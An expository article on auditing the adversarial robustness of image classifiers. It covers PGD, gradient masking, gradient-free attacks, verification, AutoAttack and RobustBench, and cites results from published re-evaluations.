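Running 100 steps of PGD from ten starting points tests about 1,000 images, a tiny fraction of the epsilon ball. Testing so few points can be enough for some models. On a linear classifier with two classes, a single FGSM step from the original image reaches the worst point in the ball, so if that step doesn't change the prediction, no other point in the ball will. Deep networks lack this guarantee because their gradients change from point to point.

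Few people would dispute the third premise, since a search that finds nothing looks the same in both cases. The fourth needs evidence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

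### How much a failed attack is worth

Someone could accept all four premises and reply that a failed attack is still some evidence of robustness. That is true, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose the claim is that a model's true robust accuracy is at least 50% at 8/255. The model passes the test if an attack leaves its accuracy at 50% or more. A model for which the claim is true always passes, because measured robust accuracy is never below true robust accuracy. Let p be the probability of the claim before the test, and m the share of models with a false claim that the attack lets through. Then

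$$P(\text{claim is true}\mid\text{model passes})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,m}$$

If p = 20% and the attack misses 70% of the models with a false claim, a pass raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.56), or about 26%. If the attack misses only 10% of them, a pass is much stronger evidence and raises the probability to about 71%, which still leaves about a 29% chance that the claim is false.

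Repeating much the same attack adds little evidence. Suppose the weaker attack is PGD-20, and among models whose robustness claims are false, PGD-100 catches only 5% of those PGD-20 missed. Also passing PGD-100 then raises the probability that a model's claim is true from 26% to 27%. A different kind of attack that caught half of those missed models would raise it to 42%. The second attack's overall success rate matters less than its success rate on models the first attack missed.

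These figures are illustrative, but the same calculation can be done with Croce and Hein's results. They attacked 25 deterministic CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. If AutoAttack's accuracies are treated as the true ones, five of the 25 had robust accuracy of at least 50%, which gives the same 20% starting point. All five passed 100 steps of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but so did ten of the other 20. A pass therefore raised the probability that a model met the 50% threshold from 20% to 33%. Three of the ten false passes were within two points of the threshold, while the worst model scored 89.48% on this test and 0.00% under AutoAttack. None of the 20 passed Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The comparison slightly favors this second attack, because AutoAttack includes it.

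### The case for PGD as a sufficient test

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starts end at similar losses, which is the best-known reason for thinking that PGD misses very little. The runs ended at very different perturbations, almost as far apart as random points in the ball and in nearly orthogonal directions. The ball seemed to contain many separate local maxima with similar losses. If so, it hardly matters which one an attack reaches, so they conjectured that no other gradient attack would do much better.

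The conjecture was nearly right for the networks they trained. On the CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured 44.75% accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD alone and 44.04% under the full AutoAttack. On the MNIST network, both Auto-PGD attacks left accuracy at 90.57%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.56%. This does not refute the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but an audit has to cover gradient-free attacks too.

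Similar final losses across PGD runs on an unfamiliar defence do not show that the runs found the worst perturbation. If a network's gradients were exactly zero, every run would stay at its random start and end with a similar loss, close to zero. PGD can also miss perturbations that other gradient attacks find. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a defence called Feature Scattering had 69.35% accuracy under PGD but 42.16% under another gradient attack with the same total number of steps. An auditor who treats PGD as sufficient for a new defence assumes that the defence's gradients are informative, which is one of the things the audit has to test.

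### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A defence can cause it by design, for example through an operation with no useful slope, or the network can learn it during training. Athalye and colleagues call masking by design "obfuscated gradients" and describe three kinds: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. Ma and colleagues added imbalanced gradients.

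Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the model has no meaningful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 130 and 131 both become 128, so the slope is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to move the value. Yet an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise 130 to 138, which rounds to 144, turning a change of 8 into a change of 16. Numerical errors can have a similar effect even without such an operation.

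Stochastic gradients come from models that use fresh random numbers for each query. If a defence shifts the image by a few random pixels, PGD computes the gradient for one shift, but the next query uses another. Each step partly undoes the previous one, and a perturbation that worked during the search may fail when the auditor scores it.

Vanishing or exploding gradients usually occur in defences that pass an image through a network many times before classifying it. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, multiplies the slopes of these passes. If each of 200 passes halves the slope, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If each doubles it, the product is too large to store. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient to choose each step, so it can still work when slopes are very small, but not when they are zero.

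When gradients are imbalanced, an attack can follow correct slopes and still go the wrong way. Many attacks use the margin loss, which is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. An attack can increase this loss by raising the wrong logit or lowering the correct one, but a change that does one may work against the other. Ma and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional classifier and an image at x = 0 that may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct logit quickly, but the wrong logit also falls and never overtakes it. Moving left raises the wrong logit until the classifier makes an error. The correct logit has the steeper slope at the start, so the attack goes right and fails. An attack that maximized only the wrong logit would have succeeded.

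Ma and colleagues traced the imbalance in several defences to label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class less than full probability and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. This tends to flatten the slopes of the wrong classes' logits. They trained networks with and without label smoothing and attacked them at 8/255. Their own attack optimizes each half of the margin loss separately, then the whole loss.

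| Training | FGSM | PGD | Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appeared to raise the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD by almost 6 points, but there was no gain under the stronger attack. An auditor who tested the ordinary network with FGSM alone would have reported 48% robust accuracy when the true figure was zero.

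Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking: an iterative attack does worse than FGSM, the accuracy curve stays flat or never reaches zero, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, and random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not. They warn that the list may not catch every case, and Ma and colleagues argue that imbalanced gradients escape such tests. Their ratio for measuring imbalance is not a reliable substitute. It was higher for the MART defence than for the Sense defence, although PGD accuracy exceeded AutoAttack accuracy by about 5 points for MART and 26 for Sense.

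### Multiplying the logits

A defender can mask gradients with one line of code. Suppose the correct logit of every correctly classified image is 10 higher than the next highest, and the defender multiplies all the logits by 20, which raises that margin to 200. The largest logit is still the largest, so the network gives every possible image the same label as before, and clean accuracy and true robust accuracy do not change.

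The effect on PGD comes from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If z is a logit, p is the probability computed from the logits, and y is the correct class, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

With a logit margin of 10, the runner-up class has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. The gradient is small, but its signs are still correct, and PGD uses only the signs. With a margin of 200, the probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The probability of the correct class becomes exactly 1, both terms of the gradient become zero, and PGD's step is therefore zero.

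PGD then never leaves its starting point. After either 20 or 100 steps, it returns the original image, or the original plus the noise from the random start. PGD-20 and PGD-100 accuracy therefore both equal clean accuracy, apart from any images that the model misclassifies because of the noise alone. Since adding steps doesn't change the result, the model passes the usual test of convergence. An auditor who looked at the gradients would see that they were all zero. Real networks have a range of margins, and images with an original margin below about 5 would still give PGD a nonzero gradient to follow.

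Training can produce large logits without any such trick. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues that had 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%, whereas AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, after which ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate result. The model that scored 89.48% under the same Auto-PGD attack and 0.00% under AutoAttack came from Pang and colleagues and had 93.52% clean accuracy. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% for their model and Pang and colleagues 31.4% for theirs, so both teams must have used attacks that worked better than Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

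The margin loss avoids the problem at a factor of 20 because multiplying its gradient by 20 does not change the signs. Changing the loss can therefore reveal more than adding steps.

### Models trained on FGSM images

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The FGSM result alone should have raised suspicion, since an attack is supposed to lower accuracy. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can contain clues about that label. The network had apparently learned to use these clues, a problem known as label leaking.

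Training on FGSM images teaches a network to classify correctly at one corner of the ball around each image, the corner that the gradient at the original image points to. The network can achieve this by classifying the whole ball correctly. It can also achieve it by bending its loss surface so that the gradient points to a harmless corner, which leaves the rest of the ball as vulnerable as before. Accuracy under FGSM can be high in both cases because the attack computes the gradient only once, at the original image.

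During single-step adversarial training, accuracy under FGSM can keep improving while accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, sometimes within one pass through the training images. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it doesn't always happen. A network from *Fast is better than free*, trained with single FGSM steps from random starting points, has 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench. The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, though the two have different architectures. An auditor therefore can't infer from single-step training that a model is broken, but can't detect the failure with FGSM either.

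### Feature Scattering

Feature Scattering is a form of adversarial training that perturbs a whole batch of images together. It moves the network's outputs for the perturbed batch away from those for the clean batch. It does this without the labels because its developers hoped to avoid label leaking. They also used heavy label smoothing. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, beginning with those in the original paper.

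| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-20, original paper | 70.5% |
| PGD-100, original paper | 68.6% |
| PGD-100 with the margin loss, original paper | 60.6% |
| Ma and colleagues' attack | 42.16% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% |

AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 32 points more than the 100-step attack, which had looked close to convergence because going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. The defence's developers had presented it as a large improvement, but in Croce and Hein's test it scored more than 7 points below the network from Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%.

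The published NeurIPS reviews of *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) show that reviewers noticed warning signs before the paper appeared. One found the 8-point gap between the PGD-100 results for two losses suspicious, because the two usually give similar accuracies by 100 steps. All three questioned the black-box results, in which images made to fool an undefended network reduced accuracy to 59.7%, lower than any white-box attack in the paper did.

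The developers replied that the figures they had entered as black-box results were from a white-box test. The reviewers accepted the explanation. One raised the score from 5 to 7 out of 10, and another moved from leaning towards rejection to accepting the paper, while still asking for stronger gradient-free attacks. The correction removed one sign of masking but did not explain the gap between the losses, which proved to be a real symptom. The third reviewer pointed out that the developers seemed to have run the attack five times and reported the run with the lowest average, instead of counting an image as broken if any run had broken it. This may have inflated the accuracies.

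Ma and colleagues' explanation, that label smoothing leaves the gradients imbalanced, fits the large difference between the losses. It may be incomplete, since their attack still left accuracy 5.5 points above AutoAttack's figure. The masking was also easier to detect than they suggest. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found a very large gap between Feature Scattering's accuracies under FGSM and AutoAttack, which it treats as a sign of masking. But an auditor has to run AutoAttack to see that gap, and the AutoAttack result is enough to show that the PGD figure is too high.

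### Masking in TRADES

Unlike Feature Scattering, which was new and unusual, TRADES is one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training. Its best-known network lost only 3.35 points when Croce and Hein tested it. TRADES trains a network to label clean images correctly while giving similar probabilities to each clean image and its perturbed version. A weight, β, controls the importance of the second aim. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) noticed that this method resembles logit pairing, whose robustness PGD had overestimated in 2018, and that nobody had tested TRADES for the same problem.

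They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and different random seeds. Some masked their gradients and some did not.

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who kept the seed with the best clean and PGD accuracy would choose the masked network, which is half as robust as the other. Li and colleagues used PGD-10 accuracy to choose a checkpoint within each run, as many researchers do. If the masking comes and goes during training, this rule will tend to select checkpoints where it is present.

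Li and colleagues then trained ten networks at each of several settings. They counted a network as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. The next table shows how many of each ten networks were masked at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
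| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Masking was most common with a low β and small batches. Lowering the learning rate helped in some cases. With β at 3 and batches of 128, reducing it to 0.01 eliminated the masking. Ten runs give only rough frequencies, so seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The one masked network at β = 6 still matters more than its frequency suggests, because 6 is a common choice for TRADES. One training run cannot show that the next run with the same settings will be free of masking.

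The masked networks seem to have overfitted to the attack used during training, much as networks trained on FGSM images do. In some of the affected stretches of training, accuracy on attacked images rose above accuracy on clean ones. Some runs later recovered without intervention, though their clean accuracy fell slightly.

To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the ball if the slopes at the attack's final point held everywhere. A value near zero normally means that the attack has reached a peak, and the value jumped when a run became masked. They propose adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. FOSC would not detect the logit-scaling trick, because the estimate is zero when all the slopes are zero, so an attack that never moved would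 appear to have converged.

### Proving a lower bound

Stronger attacks are less likely to miss an adversarial example, but they can still miss one. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues tested a defence that adds a dummy class for every real one. If the network assigns an image to the dummy class for "cat", the classifier outputs "cat". AutoAttack pushes images away from the correct class, but the network is trained to assign those images to that class's dummy, which still counts as the correct answer. The defence kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack that pushed images away from both the correct class and its dummy.

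A verification program tries to prove that no harmful perturbation exists, whereas an attack searches for one. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) builds on a simple verification method, interval bound propagation. This method takes the range of values each pixel can have within the ball and calculates the range of every quantity the network computes from those pixels.

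Suppose one unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its smallest value is 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9, and its largest is 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. The program passes this range to the next layer and continues to the logits. If the correct logit exceeds every other logit even in the worst case, the network is right at every point in the ball, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

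The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If a lies between 0 and 1, the quantity a − a is always zero, but a program that treats the two terms separately gives it a range from −1 to 1. This looseness makes some proofs fail on images that are in fact robust. A failed proof therefore does not establish vulnerability, just as a failed attack does not establish robustness. If V(ε) is the share of test images with a successful proof, then

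$$V(\varepsilon)\le R(\varepsilon)\le M_A(\varepsilon)$$

Zhang and colleagues' small verified network on RobustBench has 32.24% provable and 32.64% measured accuracy at 8/255. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. For each of the others, either a proof rules out any successful perturbation or the classifier is known to misclassify an image within the 8/255 ball. Gradient masking can't affect the proofs because they don't depend on a search.

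Such a small gap requires a network trained to be easy to verify, and a verification method that suits the training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with interval bounds and tried three ways of verifying it at 8/255. Interval bounds proved the network robust on 26.66% of the images, while two methods that are usually more precise proved it robust on only 17.32% and 8.56%. The network's true robust accuracy was the same in all three cases, so a low provable accuracy may be due more to the verifier than to the network.

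Verification programs can also contain bugs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that exposed errors in three established verifiers. And a proof covers only the norm, budget and test images the auditor chose.

The main drawback of verified networks is lower accuracy. The verified CIFAR-10 network classifies fewer than half of the clean images correctly. The loss is much smaller on MNIST, where Croce and Hein tested a network with 98.38% clean accuracy, 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. It was also the most robust MNIST model in their comparison. No network near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a comparable proven bound. The leading network's measured accuracy is more than twice that of the verified one, but RobustBench lists no provable accuracy for it. Its true robust accuracy is probably much higher than 32%, but the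 only evidence for that is failed attacks.

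## Gradient-free attacks and fixed attack suites

Few accurate networks come with a proof of robustness, so auditors have to test them with attacks. If they suspect gradient masking, they need gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's outputs. Some of these attacks use its scores (logits or probabilities), and others use just the final label. In a white-box audit, auditors use them mainly to check PGD, since a model with useless gradients still returns an output for every image.

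### Square Attack

Square Attack is a random search that keeps a change only if the model becomes less sure of the correct label. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced it for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full ε, at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square.
3. For each colour, set the perturbation throughout the square to either +ε or −ε, at random, and clip the result to valid pixel values.
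4. Run the model once on the new image and compute the margin loss.
5. Keep the new square if the loss has risen. Otherwise restore the old values.
6. Go back to step 2 until the label is wrong or the queries run out, making the square smaller at fixed points along the way.

A square that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image is 7 pixels wide. After its area has halved four times, it is 2 pixels wide. The attack finds the rough pattern of a harmful perturbation with large squares, then refines it with small ones.

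Neither rounding the pixel values nor multiplying the logits by 20 stops this search. It only compares two margins, and multiplying both by 20 doesn't change which is larger. The search needs informative scores, though. If it used only probabilities, and the computer had rounded the correct class's probability to exactly 1, every proposal would tie with the last. An auditor avoids this by using the logits.

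### The SPSA gradient estimate

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from pairs of queries. Uesato and colleagues turned this older optimisation method into an attack. Let f be the loss that the attacker wants to raise and c a small probe size. The attack draws n random lists v₁, …, vₙ, in which each entry is +1 or −1, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+c\,v_i)-f(x-c\,v_i)}{2c}\;v_i$$

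It then takes a step along ĝ and projects the result back into the ball, as PGD does.

To see why the estimate works, suppose the loss is a weighted sum of the pixel values with weights w. The fraction in the formula is then w·v, and multiplying it by the jth entry of v gives

$$w_j+\sum_{k\neq j}w_k\,v_k\,v_j$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. Each product vₖvⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the remaining terms average out to zero over many draws. But if all 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, the noise from these terms in a single draw is typically about 55 times as large as the slope wⱼ. Averaging 256 draws gives the right sign for about 61% of the pixel values, and averaging 8,192 draws gives it for about 95%. Each draw takes two queries, whereas backpropagation finds all the slopes in one forward pass and one backward pass.

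SPSA can detect changes that don't show up in the gradient. With the defence that rounds pixel values to multiples of 16, the slope at a value of 130 is zero. SPSA with a probe of size 8 still detects a difference, because it compares 122 and 138, which round to 128 and 144.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against two defences with missing or vanishing gradients. One compressed each ImageNet image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its accuracy at 2/255 was 15% under perturbations made against the undefended network and 0% under SPSA. The other, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to clean up each image in a long series of small corrections. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 75% under the strongest attack from its original paper, FGSM run on the undefended network, and about 10% under SPSA.

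### Attacks that see only the label

A defence can interfere with score-based attacks by rounding its scores or adding noise to them. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs no scores. PGD starts at or near the original image and looks for an error. The Boundary Attack starts from an error and moves towards the original:

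1. Draw images of random pixel values until the model gives one of them a wrong label.
2. Try a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance from the original unchanged.
3. If the label is still wrong, also try a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Adjust both step sizes and repeat from step 2 until the steps towards the original become negligible.

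The attack sets its sideways step size by how often the label stays wrong after a step. Near a flat decision boundary, about half of these steps should keep the label wrong. If far fewer do, the boundary bends within the length of a step, so the attack shortens its steps.

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient attacks on undefended networks, measuring the median squared ℓ2 distance. On three ImageNet networks, its perturbations were 12% to 24% longer in unsquared ℓ2 distance than those of the best gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, they were about 2% shorter. These results are impressive for an attack that uses only labels, but it minimises ℓ2 distance, so its perturbations may lie well outside an ℓ∞ budget.

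The drawback is that these attacks need many queries. Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks needing over 100,000 queries are not unusual, and that label-only attacks are much slower than score-based ones. *ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries by comparing two directions at the same distance from the original image, without measuring the exact distance to the boundary in each. If the model mislabels the image in only one direction, that direction is the better one. In tests on six ImageNet models, ADBA beat four earlier label-only attacks.

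Label-only attacks can still greatly overestimate the robustness of defended models. Croce and colleagues found that accuracies on a leaderboard based on one such attack, RayS, tended to be too high even compared with those in the original papers. Carlini and colleagues still recommend trying at least one label-only attack, because a defence has fewer ways to block it by accident.

### Transfer attacks and random noise

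A transfer attack runs PGD on a substitute model and tests the resulting images on the audited model. It often works because perturbations that fool one network tend to fool others, and it needs only one query per image. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar as possible to the audited model, such as the same network without the defence, and using images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. An adversarially trained network or a group of networks attacked together is also a good source. The choice of substitute can matter a great deal. The extra attack that lowered one RobustBench entry from 71.28% to 64.20% was a transfer attack from the network on which its developers had built the defence.

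Surviving a transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier with a denoising network in front of it. At an epsilon of 2/255, the combined model had 75% accuracy against images made to fool the classifier alone, but 0% against PGD run through the denoiser and classifier together.

Random noise is an even simpler check. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If none changes the label, at most about 0.03% of the sampled region is likely to be adversarial, but an attacker needs only one adversarial point. Random changes also mostly cancel out, so the test is informative mainly when noise does change a label. If noise succeeds on images where PGD failed, something is badly wrong with the PGD attack or the model's gradients.

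### When a gradient-free attack wins

Because PGD uses gradients, it should break nearly every image that a gradient-free attack breaks. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image, because two attacks with the same average success rate may break different images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images.

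If a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack within the same ball, the white-box attack has missed perturbations that the gradient-free attack found with less information. Either the white-box attack was poorly configured or the gradients were misleading, which is why Carlini and colleagues call this result strong evidence of gradient masking.

The results of Croce and Hein provide a test of this rule on 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. Here are five of them:

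| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature Scattering | 89.98% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Sense | 91.51% | 56.64% | 61.30% | 34.22% |

Square Attack beat cross-entropy Auto-PGD on seven of the 28 models. For each of those seven, accuracy was at least 13 points higher under Auto-PGD than under AutoAttack. Only two of the other 21 models had a gap that large (one was Sense), and the gap for the remaining 19 was below 9 points. Checking whether Square Attack beats Auto-PGD therefore identified seven of the nine badly overestimated models, with no false positives. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so some gap is guaranteed when Square Attack beats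 Auto-PGD, but not one of 13 points. The check would have helped with Feature Scattering at the time.

The size of the reversal also matters, because a small one can occur even when a model's robustness is real. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Square Attack beat cross-entropy Auto-PGD on all nine models tested, including the network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 94.88%, missing about 1% of the images.

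### What a failed gradient-free attack can't show

A model may not be robust even if its accuracy is lower under PGD than under a gradient-free attack, as expected, because both attacks may have failed. *Adversarial Interpolation Training* and Feature Scattering at least showed the reverse order. Sense did not, and the extent of its weakness became clear only when Croce and Hein changed the loss. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a careful comparison of the two attacks, running SPSA for 40 steps with a batch of 8,192, or at least 327,680 queries per image. The network scored 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and SPSA rarely did better on any single image. The paper reasonably cites this as further evidence against gradient masking. But RobustBench lists a network from the same paper at 56.03%, so the agreement between the two attacks did not mean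 that 61.1% was close to the true figure.

Randomised models can give the same image different scores on each query, so an attack that compares two scores may accept a change that only appears to help because of random variation. Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack to such models by averaging 20 queries before accepting a change. On one randomised ensemble with 82.39% clean accuracy, accuracy was still 78.61% under this adapted attack but fell to 48.81% under Auto-PGD with averaged gradients, so high accuracy under Square Attack is almost no evidence that a model like this is robust.

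An audit must also report the query budget beside a Square Attack result, just as it must report the number of steps for PGD. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on the k-winners-take-all model with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy dropped to 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines gradient attacks with a gradient-free one and fixes all their settings in advance. Croce and Hein designed it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Its standard version has four parts, and each gradient attack runs for 100 steps at a time:

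- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, from one starting point. It is fast and uses the most common loss.
- Auto-PGD with a scale-invariant loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. It guards against the vanishing gradients that large logits cause.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same number of classes. It looks for the nearest decision boundary and so searches the ball differently from PGD.
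- Square Attack with 5,000 queries, in case the gradients are useless.

The targeted version of the second attack, which aims at particular classes, was stronger than an untargeted version with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. For Feature Scattering, it lowered accuracy from 48.96% to 37.29%.

The scale-invariant loss is called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ be the logits in descending order and z_y the logit of the correct class. Then

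$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, and the denominator cancels any rescaling of the logits. If the correct class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 2 and 0, the loss is −10/12, or about −0.83. Multiplying all the logits by 20 gives the same loss, −200/240. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. The same problem would arise in the targeted version when the target is the third class, so its denominator subtracts the average of the third and fourth logits instead.

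The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. No single attack is reliable on its own. In the 2020 tests, cross-entropy Auto-PGD came within a percentage point of the best individual attack on some models but fell 89 points short on another. The largest shortfalls for the other attacks were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the DLR attack.

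AutoAttack can also warn that its own result may be unreliable. The k-winners-take-all model motivated this feature, because Square Attack, which is gradient-free, lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 further points after all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues respond to such warnings by running additional attacks designed for the model.

AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models, AutoAttack-rand, which contains only the two Auto-PGD attacks and averages the gradient over repeated queries. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used it on a network that they trained without adversarial examples and whose internal units start in random states. On CIFAR-10, the network's clean accuracy was 86.81%. At 8/255, its accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack and 76.63% under AutoAttack-rand, which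 they describe as the expected order. However, Square Attack is expected to be weak against a randomised model whether or not the gradients are informative.

Their transfer attack, which used PGD images made on a separate ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the 76.63% measured under AutoAttack-rand. The gradient attacks had therefore missed many perturbations within the ball, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the figure further. They also tested a version without one stage of training, which scored 64.98% under AutoAttack-rand and 67.05% under the transfer attack. The extra stage therefore added 11.65 points under AutoAttack-rand but only 3.54 under the transfer attack, so part of the apparent gain may be gradient masking. They quote 71.29% for the best earlier randomised defence, which is below their AutoAttack-rand result but above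 their transfer result. Nobody has shown how that earlier defence would do under the same transfer attack.

### The per-example worst case

When an auditor runs several attacks, an image should count as robust only if every attack on it failed. Suppose a model classifies images 1 to 9 of ten correctly. One attack breaks images 1 to 4 and another breaks images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves five correct images, or 50% accuracy. Together they break images 1 to 6, which leaves three correct images, or 30% accuracy.

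Measured robust accuracy combines attacks by taking the worst case for each example, which gives the 30%. Reporting only the lowest accuracy under a single attack would overstate it by 20 points. Averaging the accuracies under different attacks is worse, because adding a useless attack improves the score. A third attack that breaks nothing would raise the average from 50% to 63% without any change to the model. Croce and colleagues mention that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for reporting averages.

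For many adversarially trained models, accuracy under the strongest single attack is close to accuracy under all attacks together, because the strongest attack breaks almost every example the others do. The gap is larger when attacks fail for different reasons. One CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 tests had 29.73% accuracy under the DLR attack and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under all four attacks together.

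### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. The drops already described, which affected all but one of the 49 deterministic models, were uneven. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the median drop was 4 points. Sixteen of these models lost less than 6 points, including one that lost nothing, and the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points. This pattern suggests that the attacks used in many papers were slightly weak, and that those in a smaller number of papers had seriously failed without being noticed.

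The exception was a model for which AutoAttack gave 52.84% and the original paper reported 52.81%. Its developers had used a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. The largest drop was on MNIST, where one model's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

All nine evaluations of randomised defences, which included some models at two budgets, also found lower accuracy than originally reported, by 5.9 to 37.7 points. Some of the original papers tested only a subset of the images, so small differences may partly be sampling error.

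The re-evaluation also changed the ranking. The two highest published accuracies for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, the two models with these results scored 36.45% and 26.93% and ranked 17th and 22nd of 25.

### RobustBench

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models independently of their developers. Besides the rank and method, its columns give:

- standard accuracy, which is clean accuracy
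- robust accuracy under AutoAttack
- the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted attack
- a flag for a potentially unreliable AutoAttack result
- extra training data, architecture and place of publication

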